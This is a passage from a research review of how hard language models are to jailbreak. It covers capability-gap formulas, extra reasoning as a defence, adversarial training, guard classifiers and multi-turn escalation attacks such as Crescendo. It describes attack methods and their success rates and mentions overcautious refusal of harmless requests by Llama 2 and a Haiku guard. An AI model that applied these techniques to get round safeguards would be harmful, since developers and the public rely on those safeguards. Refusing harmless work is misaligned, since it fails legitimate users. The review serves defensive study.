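Here k sets how quickly success changes as the gap changes, and b sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. The researchers fit the formula to each target separately, so two targets with the same MMLU-Pro score can have different curves. A well-defended target would have a lower b.

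These figures are invented to show how the formula works. The target scores 80% on MMLU-Pro, k is 1 and b is 0.69, which corresponds to odds of 2.

| Attacker's score | Gap | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.39 | 33% |
| 80% | 0 | 67% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 82% |

For the weakest attacker, the right-hand side of the formula is −1.39 + 0.69 = −0.70, which gives odds of about one to two, or a success rate of 33%. If k were 2 instead of 1, the weakest attacker would succeed 11% of the time and an equally matched one 67% of the time. A large k therefore produces the kind of sharp drop that the researchers saw.

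The formula fitted the results well, accounting for 83% of the variation (R² = 0.83). But the researchers left out four models to get this figure, and early Llama models were exceptions to the trend. Someone predicting how a new model would fare wouldn't know in advance whether it would be another exception.

The formula includes the difference in capability between the attacker and the target, but not their overall level of capability. If both improve and the gap between their logits stays the same, the predicted success rate changes only if k or b does. More capable models are therefore harder to jailbreak for an attacker whose capability stays fixed, but not necessarily for one who always has access to the latest model.

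A system already in use, however, stays as capable as it was at release, while the models that people can use to attack it keep improving. In the invented example, the success rate against the same target rises from 33% to 82% as the attacker's score goes from 50% to 90%. Panfilov and colleagues draw this conclusion about open models in particular, because anyone can download one and use it for attacks. A developer can respond by attacking its own system first with the strongest available model, but this works only if it keeps testing after release.

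### What the formula predicts for human attackers

Models have become much more capable from one year to the next, while people have not. If a human attacker's capability stays fixed, the formula predicts that each new generation of models will be harder for that person to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that human red-teamers may eventually become ineffective against more capable models. Developers who rely on human testers would then find fewer weaknesses, even if just as many existed.

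Suppose a human attacker counts as scoring 80%, and future targets all have the same k and b as in the invented example. The attacker would succeed 67% of the time against a target that also scores 80%, 47% against one that scores 90%, 30% against one that scores 95% and 14% against one that scores 98%.

One weakness of the forecast is that its last step depends on a difference of only three points on the test. The logit magnifies small differences between scores near 100%. If a few of the test's questions have wrong or ambiguous answers, those differences may be weak evidence of which model is more capable, and even weaker evidence of which is harder to jailbreak.

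A deeper problem is that a single score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, stands in for both skill at attacking and skill at resisting attack. This may work for language models because their abilities tend to rise together, but human abilities are more uneven. A fraudster who would do badly on the chemistry and law questions may be very good at inventing a plausible story, and an excellent chemist may be hopeless at it, so there is no obvious score to give either of them.

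The forecast also assumes that the human works alone. An attacker can ask a strong model to suggest approaches, write the messages or run the whole attack, and the relevant gap is then between that model and the target. People also share jailbreaks that work, so an unskilled attacker can use one that someone more skilled found. The forecast is therefore more convincing for a person improvising alone than for human attackers in general.

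### Do safety scores rise with capability?

*Safetywashing* (2024) checked whether more capable models do better on existing safety benchmarks, whereas the capability-gap study used its own attacks and pairings. Across dozens of models, it found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the amount of computation used in training. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanies the paper, this was true of around half of the benchmarks.

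This could be good news, because it suggests that some kinds of safety improve with capability, without extra safety work. But the paper warns that if a safety test mostly measures general ability, a developer can present an ordinary improvement in its model as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. According to the accompanying post, safety researchers should concentrate on the problems that making models larger does not solve by itself.

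It is harder to tell from this work whether jailbreaks are one of those problems, because later researchers have cited its jailbreak results to support opposite claims. Panfilov and colleagues cite them as evidence that jailbreaks succeed less often on more capable models, while Zaremba and colleagues cite them as evidence that models pretrained with more computation tended to be less resistant to attack.

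A negative correlation means that more capable models are safer if the researchers counted successful attacks, but less safe if they counted attacks that the model resisted. Capability and training computation are different quantities, but they usually rise together, so it would be surprising if both readings were right. While its meaning is in dispute, the correlation is poor evidence for either side.

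### Time to reason as a defence

Zaremba and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's models, were pessimistic about what model size alone had achieved against attacks. They quote Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, who said of his field, "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Developers can only train a model against attacks they know about, so new jailbreaks keep replacing old ones. A defence that didn't depend on knowing the attack could stop this from happening.

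The researchers tested whether extra reasoning makes models harder to jailbreak. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them spend more or less computation on it. The researchers call this computation inference-time compute, because the model uses it while answering rather than during training. They varied it in o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models from 2024, without training either model against the attacks in the study.

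Many of the tests used arithmetic instead of harmful requests. The model received a sum and an instruction to ignore a marked section of text, where the attacker could write anything. Depending on the test, the attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. These goals are artificial, but because every sum has one right answer, it was clear whether an attack had worked.

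One of the attacks filled the marked text with demonstrations of wrong answers, as in the many-shot attack. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The results were similar when the researchers hid instructions in a web page that the model had to read to answer a question. In most of those settings, enough reasoning reduced the success rate to zero.

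The "times seven" attack failed when the model did very little reasoning, began to work when it did somewhat more, and failed again when it did a lot more. Zaremba and colleagues think the attack failed at first because the model did too little computation to follow the attacker's pattern. The initial rise in the attack's success therefore fits the case that capability creates new weaknesses, while the later fall supports the case that capable models are harder to jailbreak. However, these results come from giving a single model more time to reason, and a more capable model might not behave the same way.

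They also tried an attack that no ordinary user could carry out, in which the attacker feeds optimised numbers directly into the model in place of words. More reasoning helped against this in nearly all the tasks, but a large enough attack still worked.

### Harmful requests and human testers

Arithmetic tasks don't test much of what makes refusal difficult, so Zaremba and colleagues also tested requests that break OpenAI's content rules. They combined 60 requests from Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT test set with 35 known jailbreaks. For each request, they averaged the scores of the worst 10% of replies, which simulates an attacker who knows which few jailbreaks work best on that request. By this measure, the models became safer almost steadily as they reasoned for longer.

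The result changed when the attacker could adapt. The researchers had a smaller reasoning model rewrite each request, learn from its failures and try again up to 25 times. This attacker consistently succeeded within a few attempts, and they found little evidence that extra reasoning by the target made a difference. A weaker model beat a stronger one, which seems to conflict with the findings on the capability gap.

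Zaremba and colleagues blame the grading. Early on, the attacker usually tried to remove any sign of harmful intent from the request. A request for help with plagiarising an essay might become a question about how plagiarism checkers work. An informative answer to that question may break no rule, but the grader compared it with the original request and could still count it as a successful attack. On this explanation, the model had correctly applied its rules to the question it was asked.

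If this explanation is right, reasoning can still improve judgement, but the argument that stronger models detect the intent behind a disguise has a limit. An attacker who removes every sign of intent from the message may leave nothing for even a very capable model to detect. Both a very capable model and a mediocre one would be right to answer the question about plagiarism checkers. A developer could make the model refuse such questions, but it would then also refuse the teachers and students who ask them honestly.

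The many-shot attack on the same kind of request gave a similarly uncertain result. It succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests and up to 25% of the time after a small change of wording. More reasoning didn't appear to help with the reworded requests. The researchers also found many replies that people could reasonably classify either way.

Their test with human attackers avoids part of this problem because experts judged the results. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had found 20 prompts that worked at each level. The researchers then tested each level with the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four, to see how many also worked there.

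| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The red-teamers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but the three levels in between hardly differed. With only 20 successes at each level, a difference of one attempt could easily be chance, so the table is better evidence of a general trend than of an exact curve. The share of prompts that carried over fell by almost half, but nearly all of that drop came by the third level.

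Doubling the number of attempts needed is useful protection, but a patient attacker can overcome it. An average of 11.0 attempts per success means each attempt has about a 9% chance of working, and an average of 22.6 means about 4%. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 25 will succeed at least once about 91% of the time at the lowest reasoning level and about 68% of the time at the highest. The extra reasoning would protect better in a product that blocks users after a few failed attempts.

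### Attacks on the reasoning itself

When a model's defence depends on reasoning, attackers can target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found that a prompt could make a model cut its reasoning short, which left it more open to a many-shot attack. This "think less" attack, as they call it, worked much better on o1-mini than on the more capable o1-preview, although they warn that a different prompt might work on o1-preview too. Developers can at least monitor for the attack, because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

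Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later tested whether the benefits of reasoning extend beyond OpenAI's models. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, they studied smaller, open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, and used a simple method to control how long the models reasoned. These models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer, so the defence doesn't require a very large model or one company's private training methods.

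But they also found that the benefit depends on keeping the reasoning hidden. When an attacker could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A model may work through harmful details on its way to a refusal, and an attacker who can read those details doesn't need the final answer. Longer reasoning gives such details more chances to appear. If each passage had an independent 1% chance of containing something harmful, a text of ten passages would have about a 10% chance of including at least one harmful passage, and a text of a hundred would have about a 63% chance.

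A company that runs its own model can hide the model's reasoning or show users only a summary, but anyone who downloads an open model can read all of its reasoning. The same improvement in reasoning could therefore make a closed product safer and an open model easier to misuse, even if their final answers were identical.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesises that extra computation for reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, which would explain why some models benefit more than others. A model that has learned to handle those parts separately can use its reasoning to recognise them in a new combination and follow its safety instructions. If the parts are unfamiliar, the model has little to reason from, so reasoning for longer is of little help.

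The experiments matched this prediction. Extra reasoning added more robustness to models that were already robust, and the gains were large only for models that started out robust enough. Differences in model size did not explain the results. Reasoning seems to multiply the effect of earlier training rather than replace it, and the paper's advice is to train a model on attacked data first, even lightly, so that each additional unit of computation protects it more.

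## The case that safety work matters more than capability

People in the third camp think that capability alone makes a model only slightly easier or harder to jailbreak, and that the outcome depends mostly on what its developer does to protect it. Suppose two bookshops buy the same chat assistant. One spends months training it to resist customers' tricks and adds a program that checks every reply for spoilers. The other starts using it the same day. The two assistants are equally capable, but the second will give away far more endings.

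Panfilov and colleagues' formula is compatible with this view, because safety work should lower b, the attack success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The disagreement is about how much of the difference between models comes from b and how much from the capability gap. If safety work matters most, equally capable models should often differ widely in robustness, and scaling up a model without safety training shouldn't reliably make it harder to attack.

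### Larger models without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, tested the effect of size on two families of open models. The ten Pythia models range from 7.6 million to about 12 billion adjustable values and share the same training data, which helps isolate the effect of size. The Qwen2.5 models tested range from 0.5 billion to 14 billion adjustable values. They are newer and much more capable, but their developer has published less about their training.

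Most of the tests involved classification. The six tasks included deciding whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive and which of two words was longer. The attacks added a string of characters to the end of the text, either a random one or one chosen by a computer search to mislead the model. An attack succeeded only if the model then misclassified a text it had previously classified correctly, so a weak model's ordinary errors did not count as successful attacks.

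Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but not on every task. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about a fiftieth of its size. On the word-length task, size made no apparent difference. Larger Qwen models were somewhat more robust on film reviews but not on spam.

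The researchers also sent harmful requests to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, and larger models were consistently more robust. They think this is because the chat versions had been through safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently. Panfilov and colleagues cite the same result as early evidence that more capable models are harder to jailbreak. The result fits both explanations, because the larger models were more capable and had also had safety training. The classification tests separate the two influences better, but filtering spam is very different from deciding whether to help someone, as a chat assistant must.

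### Training on attacks

Adversarial training means attacking a model and then training it on the attacks. In each round, the researchers searched for strings that fooled the current version of the model, added 200 attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. They then attacked the new version, because strings that fooled the old one might no longer work.

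On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size, usually without making them worse at classifying ordinary texts. Increasing model size alone did not lower the rate as reliably.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they used more computation in total because each round required more. In a hypothetical example, a small model needs 20 rounds and a large one needs 5, but each round takes 100 times as much computation for the large model. The large model then learns from a quarter of the examples but uses 25 times the computation. This is a good trade if the examples come from a few expert red-teamers, but a poor one if the developer is short of chips.

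Capability therefore seems to help a model make use of safety training. It also helped the training carry over to some unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers moved the added string from the very end of the text to slightly earlier, the large models kept most of their protection, while the small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they moved the string to the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect models of any size. This failure resembles the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described, in which safety training fails on inputs too unlike its examples.

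### When attackers and defenders both spend more

Attackers can also use more computation, for example by searching longer for a string that works. The researchers asked how much an attacker would have to spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spent more on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results for each model size lay roughly along a straight line, which corresponds to a formula of this kind:

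attacker's computation = c × (defender's computation)^m

Here m is the slope of the line and c sets its height. If m is 1, an attacker has to double its computation every time the defender does. For every model size in the study, m was less than 1. If m were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only about 1.4 times as much computation when the defender doubled its own. If both double their computation, the attacker will succeed more often than before. In this sense, attackers currently have the advantage.

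But the lines for larger models favoured the defender more. One reason is that the attacks have to run the model repeatedly, and larger models take more computation to run. Suppose the defender in the example doubles its computation and also moves to a larger model, which raises c by half. The attacker now needs about 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1 times as much computation, so doubling its own is no longer enough. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it.

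That forecast extends a trend from small classifiers to models far larger than any in the study. It also assumes that the defender knows what kind of attack to expect, and the slope was worse for the defender when the attack was new. The study's main attack started its search afresh for each text, whereas someone who finds a real jailbreak that works on many requests can reuse it or post it online. However, the study also leaves out external safeguards, which could make attacks take more effort without any change to the model.

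### Four Llama models that broke the trend

The four models that Panfilov and colleagues left out of their main fit are some of the best evidence for the third view. They were the three sizes of Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B) and Llama 3 8B, all early releases from Meta. Panfilov and colleagues found that these models resisted jailbreaks far better than their capability predicted, even when the attacker was much more capable. Vicuna, a model of similar size and generation to Llama 2, was notably easier to jailbreak. All the targets had the same standing safety instructions, so the difference probably came from training.

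The two generations of Llama may have resisted attacks for different reasons. Llama 2 had a reputation for refusing too much, including some harmless requests, so some of its robustness may have come from caution that also made it less useful to ordinary users. Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training, which may have prepared it for attacks like the ones in the study.

Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so safety work on one model evidently does not protect its successors unless the developer repeats it. The later models did not become more vulnerable to every attack, though. Meng and colleagues found that two older jailbreaks worked much less often on Llama 3.1 8B than on Llama 2 7B.

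This reasoning risks being circular. Nobody outside Meta knows how much safety work went into each model, so researchers infer the amount from the model's robustness and then use it to explain that robustness. If they always do this, no result could prove the explanation wrong. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the amount of computation spent on safety training might predict robustness better than a general test score does, but developers rarely disclose that amount. Better evidence has to come from cases where the safety work is visible or where capability stays the same.

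### Does a guard need to be as capable as the model?

External safeguards are a kind of safety work whose effect is easy to see, because a researcher can add one to a model and measure the difference. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that a safeguard has to be at least as capable as the model it protects. For example, a clerk checking a bookshop assistant's replies can't tell whether it is giving away an ending in shorthand if the clerk can't read shorthand. If this is right, developers can't protect a powerful model with a much weaker one.

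Huang and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 by using their invented codes to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tried three guard models, one of which was also Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each guard read the whole conversation and checked both the incoming messages and the replies for harmful content. The researchers made six attempts at each harmful request, and also sent 100 harmless requests in code to see how many each guard would block.

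| Guard | Attack success rate | Harmless coded requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | about 65% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | close to 0% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 64% | 0% |

Haiku stopped nearly all the attacks, but only because it blocked almost everything written in an invented code. That may be acceptable in a product whose honest users never write in such codes, but it does not show that Haiku could recognise harm. GPT-4o mini missed most of the attacks and blocked some harmless requests.

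The Sonnet guard was exactly as capable as the model it protected. It blocked no harmless requests, but it cut the attack success rate by only about 10 percentage points and tripled the cost of running the system. Equal capability seems to have helped the guard avoid false alarms much more than it helped it catch attacks, perhaps because a copy of a model is likely to miss the same attacks as the original.

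The guards in this experiment were general-purpose models instructed to look for harmful content. Developers can also train classifiers specifically for the job. Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, which allow help with chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic used different attacks from Huang and colleagues, so the results are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that a guard's training for its task matters at least as much as its general capability.

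Wei and colleagues still identify a real weakness. A guard that can't interpret a message can only allow or block it without checking its content. As models learn new codes and languages, developers have to update their guards or block whatever the guards can't interpret.

### The effort needed to defeat the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of harmful requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests and describes universal jailbreaks for every system tested, so the time taken is more informative than whether the experts succeed.

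Some systems now take much longer to jailbreak. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system. Experts spent more than seven hours on the later one and had to develop a new attack. UK AISI links such progress to added protections, including new forms of safety training, classifiers that monitor conversations in real time, and faster fixes for jailbreaks that testers find.

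The two systems may also have differed in capability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguards. UK AISI's tests of a single model are more convincing. Its experts took much longer to jailbreak the model for biological misuse than for another kind of misuse. Extra protection against biological misuse can explain the difference, but general capability can't, because it was the same in both tests. The subject may also account for part of the gap, since developers can block requests more freely when few people have an innocent reason to make them.

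UK AISI also compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. It found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, so there may still be a modest relationship. Panfilov and colleagues reported a much higher R² of 0.83 after leaving out the early Llama models.

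More recent tests show large differences between companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models against combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques. They assembled 1,000 combinations at random and 500 with expert guidance. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

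| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower limits, and universal jailbreaks of this kind may not exist for those models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a post accompanying the results, attributes the strongest protection to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. It adds that other developers could adopt the same defences, because descriptions of them are public.

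Four models from four companies differ in many ways, including capability, so this table can't settle the question either. A comparison between two versions of Grok is more useful. Timm and colleagues found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 with expert guidance, and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A general rise in capability would probably affect all five areas similarly, so targeted work on biology is a more plausible explanation, although the results don't show what the developer changed.

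The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also need care, because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more powerful. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated attack of this kind that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-5.6 documentation that UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Safety work had evidently stopped low-effort attacks but not determined experts.

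### What developers reported in 2026

Developers usually release each major model with a system card, a document that describes how they tested it. These cards and the accompanying posts show what developers are doing to make their models more robust, although the developers choose the tests themselves.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell by almost four-fifths. In Astra's system card, OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques for robustness. OpenAI also says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor, so the gain doesn't seem to come from indiscriminate refusal, which may have protected Llama 2.

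But Astra is also more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so people who think more capable models are harder to jailbreak would also have predicted an improvement. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would need to test a version of Astra trained without the new techniques.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's tests, yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it. The attacks were different, but external safeguards may also explain part of the gap. OpenAI had strengthened the classifiers around GPT-5.6, whereas for Astra it worked more on the model's own refusals. If a classifier catches 90% of a model's harmful answers, a model that answers 41% of harmful requests would let about 4% past both layers, while one that answers 8.5% would let through fewer than 1%. Real safeguards probably let more through, because a disguise that gets a request past the model may also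 get the answer past the classifier.

Anthropic's results for a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 5, were less uniform. The model was more robust to misuse overall than Sonnet 4.6. In a set of cyber tests, it refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it also refused more harmless ones. It was slightly more vulnerable when an attacker wrote the opening of the model's reply and when a developer's standing instructions were themselves harmful.

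External safeguards can also improve while stopping the same number of attacks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a commentary on another Anthropic system card, notes that the safety classifiers' trigger rate on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%, with little change in measures of robustness. If that holds in ordinary use, honest users will run into the safeguards less often. This also helps safety, because a company is more likely to keep a safeguard that doesn't annoy its customers.

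### Chosen harms and open models

Safety work protects a model only where developers apply it. UK AISI found much more limited progress against other kinds of misuse than against biological misuse, partly because a classifier trained to spot one kind of harm may ignore others. Coverage was patchy even within a single kind of misuse, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A company that reports a large improvement in robustness may therefore have made its model safer in only one area.

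Attackers can also choose which model to use. Someone who can't get Claude Fable 5 to help can try Grok 4.5. If both are capable enough for the task, Claude Fable 5's stronger safeguards do little more than send the attacker to Grok 4.5. The safety of the least-protected model that can do the task then matters more than that of the best-protected one.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to protect. Their users can switch off any external safeguards and easily remove the trained refusals. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from 22 models before using them as attackers. Even Llama 2, which is unusually robust, is protected only against people who don't change its weights. When someone finds a weakness in an open model, its developer can't fix the copies that people already have.

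Developers could remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns the harmful skill. UK AISI describes early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities, but it is unclear how precisely developers can control what the model doesn't learn. This kind of safety work deliberately limits one part of a model's capability. It can succeed where refusals fail, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it lacks.

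For now, safeguards on closed models mostly give governments and companies time to prepare. UK AISI cites outside estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, and the cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly. A dangerous ability that a company guards well today may therefore be available without safeguards fairly soon. UK AISI calls the interval before then an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can use it, for example, to find and repair software weaknesses with the same ability before attackers can exploit them.

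## Does a long conversation wear down refusals?

A user who gets a refusal can send another message. A chat model reads the whole conversation before each reply, so making ten attempts in one chat differs from making one attempt in each of ten new chats. Some researchers think the conversation weakens refusals because each reply makes a later harmful reply more likely. Others think a long conversation mainly gives the attacker more tries.

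More tries raise the chance of success even if earlier messages don't make the model more likely to comply. If each try has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten tries and 72% in 25, using the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance per try and n is the number of tries. So if a single message works 5% of the time and a ten-message attack works 40% of the time, the extra tries alone could explain the difference.

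To detect an effect, researchers need to know how the chance changes from one message to the next. When it can change, the formula becomes:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the chance that the first message works, p₂ is the chance that the second works if the first fails, and so on. The table gives three invented cases with ten messages each.

| Chance of success per message | Chance of at least one success |
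|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 40% |
| Rises by one point each time, from 5% to 14% | 63% |
| Starts at 5% and halves each time | 10% |

Refusals wear down in the case that ends at 63% and grow stronger in the case that ends at 10%. But we can't tell from the final figure alone which happened, because a constant chance of about 9.5% per message would also give 63%.

### Early multi-turn attacks

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan drew attention to multi-turn attacks in 2024 with Crescendo, which escalates by building each step on the model's own replies. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, later ran an automated version against Llama 3.1 8B with 200 harmful goals. It succeeded on 149, and the other 51 runs crashed because the attacking model's input grew too long. The successful conversations averaged about three user messages, so an attack doesn't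 need a long conversation.

Also in 2024, another group published the Multi-turn Human Jailbreak dataset, which contains 537 conversations written by people. According to *M2S* (2025), which reused the dataset, human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, while automated single-message attacks had single-digit success rates against strong defences.

That gap is large, but it is between people who hold conversations and programs that send single messages. People may have done better because they are more inventive than the programs of the time or because they made more attempts. To isolate the effect of the conversation, researchers have to keep the attacker and the number of messages the same.

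### Asking again and asking in steps

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, a review of 45 multi-turn attacks that includes new experiments. They tested four models on 100 harmful requests from a public test set, under three conditions. In the direct condition, they sent each request once. In the persistence condition, an attacking model slightly reworded the request after each refusal and tried again, up to ten times. In the escalation condition, the attacking model used a method called Foot-in-the-Door, which starts with safe, related topics and gradually moves to more sensitive ones, also within ten turns.

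The table shows their attack success rates. The last column, which is not from the study, applies the retry formula to the direct rate to show what ten independent tries would achieve if every request had the same chance of working.

| Target | Direct | Persistence | Escalation | Ten independent tries (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
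| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

More tries do not fully explain the escalation rates, even though the formula comes close to them on three of the four models. The persistence rates show that when the attacker actually kept trying, it gained only 2 to 6 percentage points.

The formula fails here because its assumptions are wrong. A model may refuse some requests however often the attacker rewords them. If GPT-4o always answered 12 of the 100 requests and never answered the rest, more tries would not increase that number. Each refusal also stays in the conversation and may make the next one more likely. Sending the same reworded requests in new chats would distinguish between these explanations, but the experiment did not do this.

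Escalation outperformed persistence by 35 to 59 points with a similar number of messages. This is the clearest evidence that the content of a conversation matters as well as its length. But escalation may not be the only cause of the gap, because the escalating attacker also introduces new material and related topics, while the persistent one keeps asking almost the same question.

### Length and order

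Li and colleagues tested length and order more directly on seven open models from 2023 and 2024. They used auxiliary questions that another research group had labelled by maliciousness, followed by 50 harmful final requests. One conversation moved from mild to malicious questions, another repeated mild questions, and a third mixed the levels in random order, all with the same number of turns. The table gives the final attack success rate, with the average harmfulness score from 1 to 5 in brackets.

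| Target | Rising levels | Mild questions repeated | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% (4.84) | 96% (4.84) | 24% (3.26) |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% (4.64) | 100% (4.64) | 28% (3.48) |
| Mistral | 100% (4.64) | 90% (3.88) | 100% (4.64) |
| ChatGLM | 74% (3.94) | 66% (3.58) | 60% (3.26) |
| Qwen2 | 100% (4.86) | 96% (4.86) | 94% (4.08) |
| Llama 3 | 82% (4.06) | 46% (3.06) | 48% (2.86) |
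| Gemma 2 9B | 72% (3.62) | 48% (2.94) | 66% (3.14) |

Rising levels had the highest average success rate, at 89%, compared with 77% for repeated mild questions and 60% for random order. Li and colleagues read this as evidence that attackers succeed by organising a conversation well, not just by making it longer. But rising levels clearly beat both alternatives only on Llama 3. They did no better than repeated mild questions on either Vicuna model, and no better than random order on Mistral. On Qwen2, the differences were two or three requests out of 50.

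The study pays too little attention to the high rates for repeated mild questions. These conversations never escalated before the final request, yet they reached at least 90% on four models. Either the accumulated text made those models more compliant, or they would have answered many of the final requests anyway. The reported gains over the starting rate, such as 96 points on Qwen2, favour the first explanation on several models. So escalation seems to help on better-defended models, while a conversation without it can be enough on weaker ones.

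A further test varied how quickly the conversation escalated while keeping the end point the same. The average final success rate ranged from 71% to 90% across seven escalation schedules, and the best schedule differed from model to model. Success did not always rise as the conversation went on. Under one schedule, Qwen2's rate fell from 90% after the second step to 10% after the fourth, so each additional message did not simply wear down its refusals.

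### How much success comes from searching

Many automated attacks retry messages, go back to an earlier point in the conversation or start again with a new plan, which gives them more chances to succeed. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much these extra chances help by running five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests.

With the larger budget, each attack kept its original settings and could exchange up to 50 messages and replies with the target. With the smaller budget, each attack was limited to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not restart. The researchers also rescored the small-budget results under a stricter rule that counted an answer only if three different automated judges agreed it was harmful.

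| Attack | GPT-4o: large budget | GPT-4o: small budget | GPT-4o: small budget, strict judging | GPT-5: large budget | GPT-5: small budget | GPT-5: small budget, strict judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
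| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

The success rates of Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming fell by 12 to 35 points when they had fewer tries, so a good part of their reported success came from searching through many conversations. Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door, which both work by escalation, did almost as well with fewer tries. Crescendo did slightly better on GPT-4o with the smaller budget, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

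The strict results cast some doubt on the size of the escalation effect. Li and colleagues used Foot-in-the-Door for their escalation condition, and it succeeded 71% of the time on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues found a success rate of almost 80% with the attack's own judge but under 18% when all three judges had to agree. The two studies used different requests and judges, and Li and colleagues' comparison is still fair in the sense that they applied one judge to all their conditions. But if many replies in an escalating conversation only come close to the harmful answer, a lenient judge will exaggerate the advantage of escalation over persistence.

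Crescendo's results depend less on lenient judging. With ten exchanges and strict judging, it still succeeded on two-thirds of requests to GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who only repeated the request, so they can't say how much of this success repetition alone would have achieved.

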